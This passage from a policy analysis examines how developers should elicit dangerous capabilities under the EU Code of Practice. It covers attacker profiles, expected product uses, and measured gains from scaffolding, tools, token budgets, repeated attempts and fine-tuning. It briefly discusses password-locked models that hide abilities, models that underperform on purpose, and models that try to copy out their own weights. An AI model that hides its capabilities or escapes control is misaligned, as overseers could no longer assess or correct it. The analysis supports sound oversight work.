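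A weakly elicited test can rule out little by itself. In the earlier example, a thorough test detects a dangerous ability 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, neither with false alarms. If the chance that the model has the ability was 5% before testing, a failure on the thorough test lowers it to about 0.5%, but a failure on the weak test lowers it only to about 3.6%. Repeating the weak test adds little if it misses the ability for the same reason each time, for example because the model never has the tools it needs.

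A simple test can still be conclusive if it is likely to overstate what the model can do. For example, testers might break a cyberattack into ten steps and give the model generous hints at each one, including the correct result of the previous step. If the model can't complete even the easiest steps, it is very unlikely to manage the whole attack unaided. This test needs no advanced scaffolding. A simple test can also be enough when the model scores far below the threshold. If a model scores 2% against a threshold of 50%, and the strongest methods have never added more than 20 points to the scores of similar models, little doubt remains. That conclusion depends mostly on the earlier, well-elicited tests of similar models, and it would weaken if a much more powerful method appeared.

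Proportionality can lead to circular reasoning. A developer tests a model lightly, gets a low score, concludes that the risk is low, and cites the low risk to justify the light testing. To avoid this, the developer needs a view of the risk that does not depend on that test. The Code provides for this by requiring signatories to gather information from outside their own evaluations, such as what other companies' models can do. If a competitor's model of similar size and training has shown a dangerous ability, a low score from a light test should prompt a better test. The recitals also invoke the precautionary principle where the available data do not yet allow a complete assessment of the risk.

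Under the recital on alternative means, the developer must "demonstrate" that its method achieves equal or superior results. For example, a company might find that putting 50 worked examples in the prompt elicits as much capability from its models as fine-tuning does, at a tenth of the cost. To demonstrate this, it would have to use both methods on at least some of its models, so the recital favors companies that have already done the more expensive fine-tuning.

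Assuming that a model is dangerous and applying the developer's strongest safeguards does not replace the most demanding elicitation. A developer might also argue that it does, since the recital refers to safety "outcomes" and not test scores, and the decision may well be safe. But the Code still requires the developer to report on the model's risks when fully elicited, and it is hard to know whether safeguards are strong enough without knowing what capabilities they have to contain.

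### A method published four months before release

Suppose the university group publishes its fine-tuning method on 1 March, and a signatory releases a new model on 1 July after testing it only with tools and repeated attempts. The model scored 41% on cyberattack tasks, below the 50% threshold, so the company classed it as below the dangerous level.

The company could argue that the method was too new. In March, the evidence for it came from one paper and two models, and techniques that work in one laboratory often work less well in others. If the company had finished testing in February, it could also argue that the Code does not require developers to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

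That last argument is weak. The rule that a better evaluation method can require a new assessment concerns existing Model Reports, so it does not directly cover a model awaiting its first release. But it would be strange if a developer could be required to reassess a model already on the market because of a better method, yet could ignore that method for an unreleased model. The company also had enough time, since four months contain about 85 business days and, under the Code, a period of at least 20 is appropriate for most evaluations.

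Whether the omission is excusable also depends on the model's score. If the method added 12 points to this model too, the result would be 53%, above the threshold. A safety margin based on the published gain would have been enough to change the verdict. If the model had scored 20%, even twice that gain would have left it at 44%. Read literally, Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques at either score, but the omission would be much easier to excuse at 20%.

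The company's reasons would probably decide a close case. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their justification for choosing a method if they rely on it to comply. A company that tried the new method on a smaller model in April, found no gain and recorded the result would have a good defence, even if the method later proved powerful. Leaving the method out only to protect the release date would be a poor defence, and never having heard of it would be little better, because a developer cannot work at the forefront of research without following that research.

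If the AI Office had put the method on a register in May, there would be little dispute about a breach. Without a register, the case for a breach is strong if a second team had reproduced the gain by then and the company recorded no good reason for leaving the method out. If nobody had reproduced it, the answer would depend on whether a single paper can move the forefront of research, which the Code's definition leaves open.

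## Matching what attackers and ordinary users could do

The two minimums in Appendix 3.2, matching *misuse actors* (people or groups who might use the model to cause harm) and matching expected use, compare a developer's testing with what other people could do. A tester can therefore work out the minimum test for each from facts about attackers or products, and neither minimum depends on where the forefront of research lies.

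### From a risk scenario to a minimum test

For misuse actors, developers start by following Measure 2.2 of the Code and writing scenarios in which each systemic risk might materialise. A useful scenario names an actor, a harm and a route to that harm. Anthropic's risk assessments map all three, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The tester then works out the actor's skill, money, time and access to the model, and uses these to determine which elicitation methods the actor could carry out.

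Suppose a criminal gang wants to use a model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. The developer assumes that the gang has five members, including one capable programmer, with three months, ordinary paid accounts and €30,000 to spend on using the model. The gang could write careful prompts, download free scaffolding and let the model try each task many times. It could not fine-tune the model unless the developer sold that service.

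The budget implies a minimum number of attempts. If the attack consists of 15 tasks and each attempt at a task costs €20, the gang can afford 1,500 attempts, or 100 per task. A developer that allowed the model ten attempts per task would not have matched the gang's effort.

But repeated attempts help only an attacker who can recognise a success. The gang would know at once whether the model had got into a network, but someone who asks for 100 versions of a laboratory procedure may not be able to tell which one works. A test that counts the best of 100 would therefore overstate what that person could achieve.

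The gang does not need to build its own tools either, because it could subscribe to a commercial *agent*, a product in which a model carries out long tasks with little supervision. Even unskilled attackers can therefore have professional scaffolding, so a test meant to match what they can do should include any tools they could buy.

### Who counts as a relevant attacker

Samwald and colleagues did not define "misuse actors" or specify their budget or skill. Measure 2.2 calls only for scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail. Another developer could start from the same risk and assume a lone amateur with €500, who could afford 25 attempts across all 15 tasks. Both developers could claim to have matched their attacker. An inspector could check whether each test fitted its assumed attacker, but would need some other reason to reject the assumption.

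The Code's descriptions of the risks from cyberattacks and from weapons such as biological ones include both lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers matter most for unskilled attackers, but a developer that considered only them would leave out part of the risk, because greater impact matters most for attackers who are already capable.

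The number of attackers also matters, and the Code lists it among the possible sources of risk. Suppose 50 groups work independently and each has a 5% chance of discovering a much better way to elicit the model. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. A developer that matched only a typical group would probably miss the method, and the successful group might share it with the others.

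When RAND, an American research organisation, assessed how well different attackers could steal a model's weights, it sorted them into five levels, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. It scored each level by its most capable member for the attack in question. Testers could do the same by matching the most capable attacker that a scenario plausibly includes.

### Borrowing a definition from the security rules

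The Code is more specific about the attackers that a developer's own security must stop. Under Measure 6.1, these include "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these threats as hostile operations by non-state groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The groups already have major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the organisation they target.

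This definition does not govern Appendix 3.2, which uses a different term, but it could still serve as a benchmark. It suits cyberattack scenarios, since the hospital gang is a smaller version of what it describes, and it would stop a developer from assuming that every attacker is an amateur.

The definition fits biological weapons poorly. It assumes ten cybersecurity professionals, who would lack a virologist's expertise. They also differ from the people in a scenario about lower barriers to entry, who have little relevant training. The access condition describes someone breaking into the developer's systems, but a person who misuses a model may be a paying customer. The definition also leaves out states and insiders, which a developer has to consider separately when planning its security.

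The €1 million budget is hard to translate into elicitation effort because it covers the whole operation. Paying ten people €8,000 a month for four months would use €320,000 of it. But the budget leaves out what the group already owns. RAND warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a misleading guide to what a state or another group with existing tools would spend. Likewise, a gang that has built scaffolding for one model can reuse it on the next for almost nothing.

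The format of the definition is more useful than its numbers. The AI Office could publish a similar profile for each major risk, giving the number of people, their expertise, time and budget, and what they already have. A profile for a biological scenario might describe two biology graduates and a competent programmer with six months and €50,000. Inspectors could then hold every developer to the same assumption.

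A developer need not work as many hours as such a group to match it, because its staff know the model better and should get results faster. Ten people working for three months put in 30 person-months, while under the Code 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. One way to check for a match comes from METR's template for complying with the Code, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which considers whether someone with general experience of language models, but no special knowledge of this one, could roughly equal the company's best results using a simple existing scaffold. A developer could test this by giving outsiders the attacker's assumed resources. If they outscored its own testers, the developer would clearly have missed the minimum. If they didn't, a better outside team might still outscore the developer's testers.

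### Models behind an interface and models anyone can download

An attacker's access to the model can matter more than their budget. The table compares a model that people can use only through the developer's interface with one whose weights they can download.

| | Interface only | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scaffolding | Available | Available |
| Repeated attempts | Up to the developer's rate limits | Up to the attacker's computing power |
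| Fine-tuning | Only if the developer offers it | Available |
| Getting past refusals | By rewording requests | Also by further training |
| Developer's control after release | Can monitor, ban users or withdraw the model | Almost none |

Restricting access can therefore reduce what a developer has to match, but the duty to use state-of-the-art techniques may still require it to fine-tune the model. METR's template suggests checking the identity of customers who want advanced cyberattack capabilities and sending other people's requests to a weaker model.

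Such restrictions should count only to the extent that they work. According to the template, attackers can split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and spread them across several models. A realistic test would therefore let testers combine the model with others, including downloadable ones that have no working safeguards. The best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

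Theft can also give an attacker unrestricted access to a restricted model. If a developer has designed its security to stop criminals but not states, it should assume, in any scenario with a state attacker, that the state can obtain the weights and fine-tune them. The developer would be inconsistent if it planned for such a theft in one document and assumed in another that the attacker had only an ordinary account.

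If the developer publishes the weights, testers have to fine-tune the model to match what even modestly equipped attackers could do. The developer also can't take the weights back when attackers find better methods.

### What a fixed budget will buy in a year

An attacker with a fixed budget can do more each year as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that rate continues, in *t* years an attacker with budget *B* will be able to reach a score that would cost *B* × 13<sup>*t*</sup> today.

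For the hospital gang's €30,000, the tester's bill would be:

- about €108,000 to match the gang in six months
- €390,000 to match it in a year
- about €5.1 million to match it in two years.

The rate also depends on how recently a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Matching today what the gang could do in a year would cost €2.25 million at the first rate and €141,000 at the second. The higher figure is more relevant to an ability that has only just appeared, but it is probably too high even then, because the decline slows during the year.

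Appendix 3.2 does not say whether testers must match today's attackers or next year's. The code leaves later gains in capability to the safety margin, which suggests that testers need only match today's. But a scenario can describe an attack after release, and the relevant attackers are then those of that time. Looking six months ahead would be reasonable for a model behind an interface, since developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The horizon should be longer for models with downloadable weights.

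Benchmark costs are only a rough guide to any of this, mainly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a score, which usually means switching to a newer model. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question. An attacker who switches models is not getting more out of the old one, so the 13-fold rate probably overstates how fast someone with a fixed budget can get more out of the particular model that a developer is testing.

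The calculation also works only for scores that some model can already reach. If next year's attackers achieve something that no current model can, a tester could not match them today on any budget.

The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, not cyberattacks or laboratory work. The rate at which prices fall varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold on two mathematics tests, and Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found a range from 9-fold to 900-fold across different levels of performance. Some of the fall may not carry over to real tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall. That brittleness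 would matter in an attack with many steps, which one mistake can ruin.

Finally, computing is only part of an attacker's costs. If the gang's €30,000 were part of a €200,000 budget, the other €170,000 for wages and equipment would not shrink 13-fold in a year. A tester should apply the rate only to the money the attacker would spend on using the model.

### Scenarios without an attacker

Some scenarios have no misuse actor to match. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without anyone intending harm. The same is true of accidents with biological or chemical materials, which the Code groups with attacks. The requirement about misuse actors has no effect in these cases, unless someone deliberately releases a model from human control.

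The term "misuse actor" does not naturally describe the model being misused, though a developer might read it that way. The Code's security rules do something similar, since their definition of insider threats includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

The general duty of state-of-the-art elicitation and the requirement to match expected use still apply. The glossary defines "use" to include use by the developer, so the developer should count the research and coding assistants it runs on its own systems as part of expected use. These may have more computing power and wider permissions than any product it sells. If testers gave the model only the tools that customers get, they would miss the setting where loss of control may be most plausible.

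### From product plans to test conditions

The Code's procedure for expected use starts with the integrations (products and other systems built around the model) that the developer plans or is considering. It then adds integrations that currently exist for similar models, if the developer knows of them and "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model. The glossary defines similar models by what they can do, so competitors' models can count. For each integration, testers list the tools, scaffolding, computing power and permissions it gives the model, then provide at least the equivalent in the test.

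Suppose a developer plans a coding assistant that can run commands, search the web and work unattended for eight hours. A test without web access that stops after 30 minutes would not meet the requirement. If the developer is also considering a version that remembers earlier sessions, the test should include memory too, because "considered" covers more than firm plans. An inspector could check this by comparing product documents with test settings, which is much easier than judging whether a hypothetical group of attackers is realistic.

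The Code joins the developer's own integrations and those of similar models with "and/or", which probably allows for models that have integrations of only one kind. A developer might argue that it can choose one group and ignore the other, but that reading would make the detailed conditions on similar models almost pointless.

A developer with ten planned products does not have to test every combination of those products' tools. For each risk, it could test the setup most likely to bring out the dangerous ability. That setup may not be the one with the most tools, because a model can perform worse when it has too many to choose from.

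The same AI system can behave differently with different users. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending machine business. In Anthropic's offices, a later version with a second AI agent as chief executive did much better than the original. With new users at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, that same version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Tests of how a model tends to behave should therefore include people who try to manipulate it, as some real users will.

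### Products that other companies build

Matching expected use is hardest when other companies build the products. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between model developers, the companies that build systems with the models, and the companies that deploy those systems. A start-up may keep its scaffolding secret, so the model's developer sees the requests but not the program that sends them. The Code requires the developer to document such integrations only as far as it knows about them.

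Integrations of similar models count only if the developer knows of them, so a developer could reduce its duty by not looking for them. Other parts of the Code make this harder. Developers must monitor their models after release, and the suggested methods include collecting user feedback and watching software repositories. The recitals also call on developers to consider surrounding software and computing power "as reasonably foreseeable", which doesn't depend on what a developer actually knows. If a dozen popular products already let models control a web browser, a developer should foresee that its next model will control one too. A use that nobody could have foreseen may require a new assessment, but only after the model is on the market.

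The phrase "cannot exclude a similar use", by contrast, covers too much. A company that sells general access to a model can rule out very few uses, so the phrase, read literally, would require it to match every agent product it knows of for any similar model, of which there could be hundreds.

Technical limits can exclude some uses, such as when the interface does not let the model call outside tools. A developer that publishes its model's weights can exclude almost no uses. A ban in the terms of service is much weaker than a technical limit, because it forbids a use without preventing it. The Code suggests that developers collect information about breaches of such bans.

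Testers could group the known products by what they let a model do, such as control a browser, run code, remember past work or coordinate with copies of itself. They would then recreate the strongest product in each group and give a reason for any group they left out. Under this approach, a developer could not test its model only as a chatbot if customers were already running competitors' models in teams.

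## What fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and computing power add to a score

Testers who know which attackers and products they have to match must still decide how much work to put into each technique. Appendix 3.2 lists six techniques as examples but does not specify how much work each one requires. In published experiments, some of these techniques have changed a model's score by more than 20 percentage points, while others have added almost nothing. A technique that helps one model can also make another perform worse.

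Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare such techniques. They converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training compute that would have improved the model by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. They drew on other people's results and ran no experiments of their own.

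METR (2024) tested agents built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI's own work on the models after their initial training raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, according to PulseAugur's summary, *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4, finding significant capability gains*. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 produced a similar gain. METR's changes to prompts and tools added less, and the gain was not statistically significant. Outsiders seemed able to do little to improve a model its developer had already trained competently.

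In guidelines it published at the same time, METR (2024) still asked testers to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", a standard close to the Code's "can likely be attained". Later experiments, especially on computing power, have shown much larger gains than METR's first experiments.

### Prompts

To improve a prompt, a tester reads the model's failed attempts, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. This takes staff time but little computing power. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported doing this when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The model can also rewrite the prompt itself. In one method studied in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the model reads its latest failed attempt at a hacking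 task and revises its own prompt before trying again.

The effect of prompting is hard to isolate because testers tend to change prompts, tools and scaffolding together. The combined effect of these changes can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of software engineering tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

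The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes current elicitation methods as poorly transferable across models and tasks. A developer therefore can't show that its prompting was adequate by pointing to a prompt that worked well on an earlier model.

### Scaffolding

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. In the simplest, the model repeatedly took an action and read the result. In the second, the model wrote a full plan before it received any tools. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. Five models from three companies had three attempts at each of 139 questions.

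On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 20 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures count crashed runs as failures, and a defect in the connecting software crashed many of the Claude runs. When Starace excluded the affected runs, the gap rose to 28 points for Opus and 22 for Sonnet, so a tester who had not investigated the crashes would have measured only half of the effect on Opus.

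Scaffolding accounts for only part of the 28 points, because the simplest scaffold also had a different web-browsing tool. Opus, the most capable Claude model in the comparison, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that a stronger model needs less elicitation.

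METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) seems to contradict this. It compares Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR measured each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

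The two results are compatible. METR compared one competent scaffold with another, and years of commercial work on a product do not guarantee an advantage in tests that run without a human user. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with the simple loop and GPT-5 with the elaborate scaffold. The best scaffold depends on the model and the task, so testers have to try several.

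Scaffolding mainly requires skilled labour. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main study of time horizons and did less tuning for the others. AI may take over some of this work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one model builds a scaffold for another. The builder receives a 2% sample of the benchmark and revises its design after studying the failures, but loses marks for using too many trial runs.

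Scaffolding may matter less for propensities, which Appendix 3.2 also covers. Starace cites a 2026 study by Gringras that tested six models in four configurations and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same.

### Tools

Testers can give a model a command line, a place to run code, a web browser, a file editor or specialist software. Most of the cost comes from building an environment where the model can use these tools without harming anyone outside the test.

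A missing tool can make a task impossible, since a model that cannot send commands cannot break into a practice network. A better version of a tool the model already has may add much less. Codex has a more sophisticated file editor than METR's scaffolds, for example, but GPT-5 did no better with it overall.

Tools also affect how much other techniques can achieve. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, concludes that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. A developer that allows long runs but gives the model no way to check its answers may see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model has reached its limit.

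### Longer runs and higher limits

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually stop a run after a set number of tokens, steps or hours, but they can raise these caps and any rate limits. Long runs need *context compaction*, which replaces the early part of a run with a summary so that the model has room to continue.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The table shows average results on five of those benchmarks. The first gain comes from raising the token limit, the second from letting a model submit more than one answer within a run, and the third from dividing the same number of tokens among ten shorter runs instead of using them in one long run.

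| Benchmark | Usual limit and tested limit (tokens) | Higher limit | More submissions | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | +1.3 points | +10.4 points | +6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
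| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000; 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000; 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the reported spread around the 11.7-point gain is almost as large as the gain. The last two columns also favor the models, because they count a task as solved if any answer was good enough, even if the model could not have identified it. In half of the runs, the testers told the model after each submission whether its answer was right.

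The usual token limits for the two software benchmarks were already high, so the table doesn't show that software tasks need few tokens. AISI's briefing reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. A developer that claims to have "adapted test-time compute" could have started from almost any limit, so the claim means little without both the starting and final limits.

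Cyberattack tasks show some of the clearest gains from larger token budgets. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite were solved only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. One AISI test, a simulated 32-step attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For current frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated time horizon on AISI's narrower cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

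These longer runs are fairly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the company Irregular from March 2026.

Testers can also record why each run ended. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether their answers were right, 39% of the unsuccessful runs on TerminalBench ended because the model had used all its tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, about 1% ended for that reason, and nearly all the other failures came after the model had begun to repeat itself. Raising the token limit is an obvious next step for TerminalBench, but the repetition on SWE-Bench Pro calls for a different technique.

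### Repeated attempts

If a model has probability *p* of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Testers have allowed quite different numbers of attempts (*k*) at hacking tasks. A table by Wei and colleagues lists 10 attempts in the British and American institutes' test of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's test of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it at least once about 40% of the time with 10 attempts, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30, yet all three teams could truthfully report that they had used repeated attempts.

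The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely, but a model may misunderstand a task in the same way every time. Applying the formula to an average score also assumes that every task is equally hard. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is 5%, but after 30 attempts at each task it will have solved about 48% of them, rather than the 79% the formula gives. Wei and colleagues avoid this error by running each task 12 times and calculating each task's success rate separately.

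Some attackers can make only a few attempts. Wei and colleagues point out that a real login page may lock an account after several failures, whereas someone cracking a file on their own computer can retry as often as they like. Thirty attempts would suit a test of file cracking but would exaggerate the danger to a login page, unless the attacker has many similar targets.

With a fixed token budget, making more attempts also means shortening each one. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter runs scored higher than one long run once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, this happened only at 9 to 10 million tokens, because each run needed many tokens to make any progress. Three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse on FrontierMath with ten shorter runs than with one long run, even at the highest token limit. A rule requiring ten attempts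 could therefore lower these models' scores if testers shortened each run to stay within the same budget.

### Fine-tuning

Testers collect examples of successful work on tasks similar to those in the test, fine-tune the model on them, and then test it on tasks it has not seen. Davidson and colleagues put the typical cost at less than 1% of the original training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that could still be up to $1 million.

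An attacker may spend far less. Wei and colleagues assumed a budget of eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, which would cost $24 at a rental price of $3 an hour. They considered five ways to improve Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, as a hacking agent: repeated attempts, longer runs, prompt revision, scaffold revision and self-training. In self-training, which involves no stronger model or human expert, the model tries practice tasks, software checks which attempts worked, and the attacker fine-tunes the model on the successes.

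Within that budget, an attacker could raise the agent's performance on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles from a high-school competition, by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A model that started at 50% would end up above 70%. The figure shows how much an attacker can achieve on a small budget by choosing among these methods, so the gain can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone. The puzzles also suit fine-tuning unusually well because software can check answers immediately. Fine-tuning a model for laboratory biology would cost much more because it would require examples that experts had checked.

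Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability that a model has but does not show. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to elicit those abilities without the password. Fine-tuning was the most effective method, and giving the models a few worked examples was moderately effective.

### Whether the gains level off

Each additional unit of effort usually adds less to a score than the one before. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that pattern continued, the model would reach a 50% threshold at around 650 million tokens. Going from 5% to 30% needs 48 million more tokens, while going from 30% to 50%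 would need about 600 million more.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, best known from chess, to track four agent systems as their budgets grow from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compares them with a model that makes many separate attempts and keeps the best. If that model makes ten times as many attempts, the odds are ten to one that its best answer will be better than it would have been with the original number, which is worth 400 Elo points. For a time, the agents gain more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, presumably because they build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets they are still improving, but a tenfold increase gains them less than 400 points.

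On some tests, scores stop rising with more computing power. METR raised the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's measured time horizon barely changed. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers ten leading models, also finds that longer runs eventually stop helping. Repeated attempts produced more correct answers, but the models had trouble identifying them. By contrast, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

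A plateau may also disappear when testers change their method. On HealthBench, all six models stopped benefiting from longer runs within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens, but dividing the tokens among ten runs raised the average success rate from 50% to 78%. The two results are scored differently, and the second credits a model with the best of its ten answers, so the improvement in practice would be smaller. A developer that had tried only longer runs would still have had no reason to expect any improvement.

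AISI describes a similar change in cyber tests. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely improved results, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI can't say exactly how much of this came from the models and how much from scaffolding that could compact long runs. Older models gained less from similar scaffolding, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the models. A plateau in last year's model is therefore weak evidence that this year's model will plateau at the same point.

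### Fixed lists and open lists

A law could require particular techniques in wording that lets an inspector check whether they were used. The table gives possible wording for each example in Appendix 3.2 and lists repeated attempts separately.

| Technique | Possible wording | How a developer could comply badly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Testers must read at least 50 failed runs, revise the prompt and record the score before and after | Make trivial revisions |
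| Scaffolding | Testers must try at least two scaffolds, including that of the developer's main agent product, and report the higher score | Choose two that are almost the same |
| Tools | Testers must provide every relevant tool available to the model in the developer's products | Leave a tool badly configured |
| Test-time compute | Testers must report scores at 1, 10 and 50 million tokens | Choose tasks too short to need them |
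| Rate limits | Testers must report how many runs ended because of a cap on requests, time or tokens, and repeat them with a higher cap | Raise the cap only slightly |
| Repeated attempts | Testers must make at least ten attempts per task without shortening them | Count only the average score |
| Fine-tuning | Testers must train the model on tasks of the same kind as the test and report the score before and after | Use too few examples |

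An inspector could check most of these requirements from test records in a few days, but the numbers in them would soon be out of date. FrontierMath's early scaffold allowed 100,000 tokens, a common limit is now 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues still found gains as the limit rose to 10 million. AISI now calls its former standard of 2.5 million tokens relatively low for hacking tasks. It still uses that limit to compare models, because without it success rates are too high to calculate time horizons.

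Methods also go out of date. A law requiring testers to split a fixed budget into ten attempts would have suited the models of 2025 better than those of 2026. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that scaffolding or later training might improve radically after release and make a downloadable model much more dangerous. A list of methods cannot name a technique that nobody has invented, but broad terms last longer than narrow ones. The term "scaffolding", for example, still covers a scaffold built by another AI model.

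An open list like the one in Appendix 3.2 avoids this problem but leaves developers and inspectors less certain what is enough. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison shows how much practice varied under such wording. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported several techniques, though OpenAI did not specify which evaluations used some of them. The institute found no mention of elicitation techniques for the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). Not all of these companies had signed the Code, and some may have used techniques they did not report.

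The revisable list suggested earlier for standards would work here too. The law would use broad terms, and the numbers would go in guidance that a regulator updates every few months.

### The cost of eliciting every release

Developers can object that full elicitation for every release would cost too much. A company may release several versions of a model in a year, and each could need its own prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for every serious risk. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, though, many companies already state in their policies that they intend to avoid underestimating their models' full capabilities.

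The computing cost of today's hacking tests only weakly supports this objection. Five runs on each of the 71 short tasks in AISI's suite, at $10 a run, would cost about $3,550. Using three scaffolds on four versions of a model would bring the total to about $42,600, which is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The objection is stronger for longer tasks. AISI finds that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. At the top price in its cyber tests, about $60 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $1,200. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks, at a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $600,000. Engineers would also have to build the tasks, keep the test environment running for days and review the failed attempts, and their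 time is probably harder to find than the money.

The usual reply is that developers can reserve full elicitation for models near a threshold. If full elicitation has never added more than 28 points to a company's basic test scores, the company can reasonably skip it for a model that scores 8% against a threshold of 50%. A model that scores 30% would need full elicitation, because a gain the company has already seen could take it past the threshold. The Code's lighter tests between assessments and its exemption for similar models follow the same logic.

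This works only if past gains are a good guide to future ones. Newer models have generally gained more from extra computing power than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models could be too small for the model that most needs further testing. The company could protect itself by including some very long runs in its basic test. A single long run shows roughly what the model would have scored at every shorter length, so the company could plot the whole curve without separate shorter runs. If the score was still rising at the end, the company would have a reason to test further even if the model was well below the threshold.

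Reserving effort in this way saves the most money for companies whose models are far from dangerous. The leading developers, which can best afford the tests, will save less because more of their new models will score near or above a threshold.

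## Which version of the model is tested, and models that underperform on purpose

A developer can spend months on these elicitation techniques and still learn little if it tests the wrong version of the model. A model usually has several versions, including the one on sale, a cheaper one, one tuned for programming, snapshots from earlier in training, and sometimes a helpful-only version that only the safety team uses. One version may score far higher than another on the same test.

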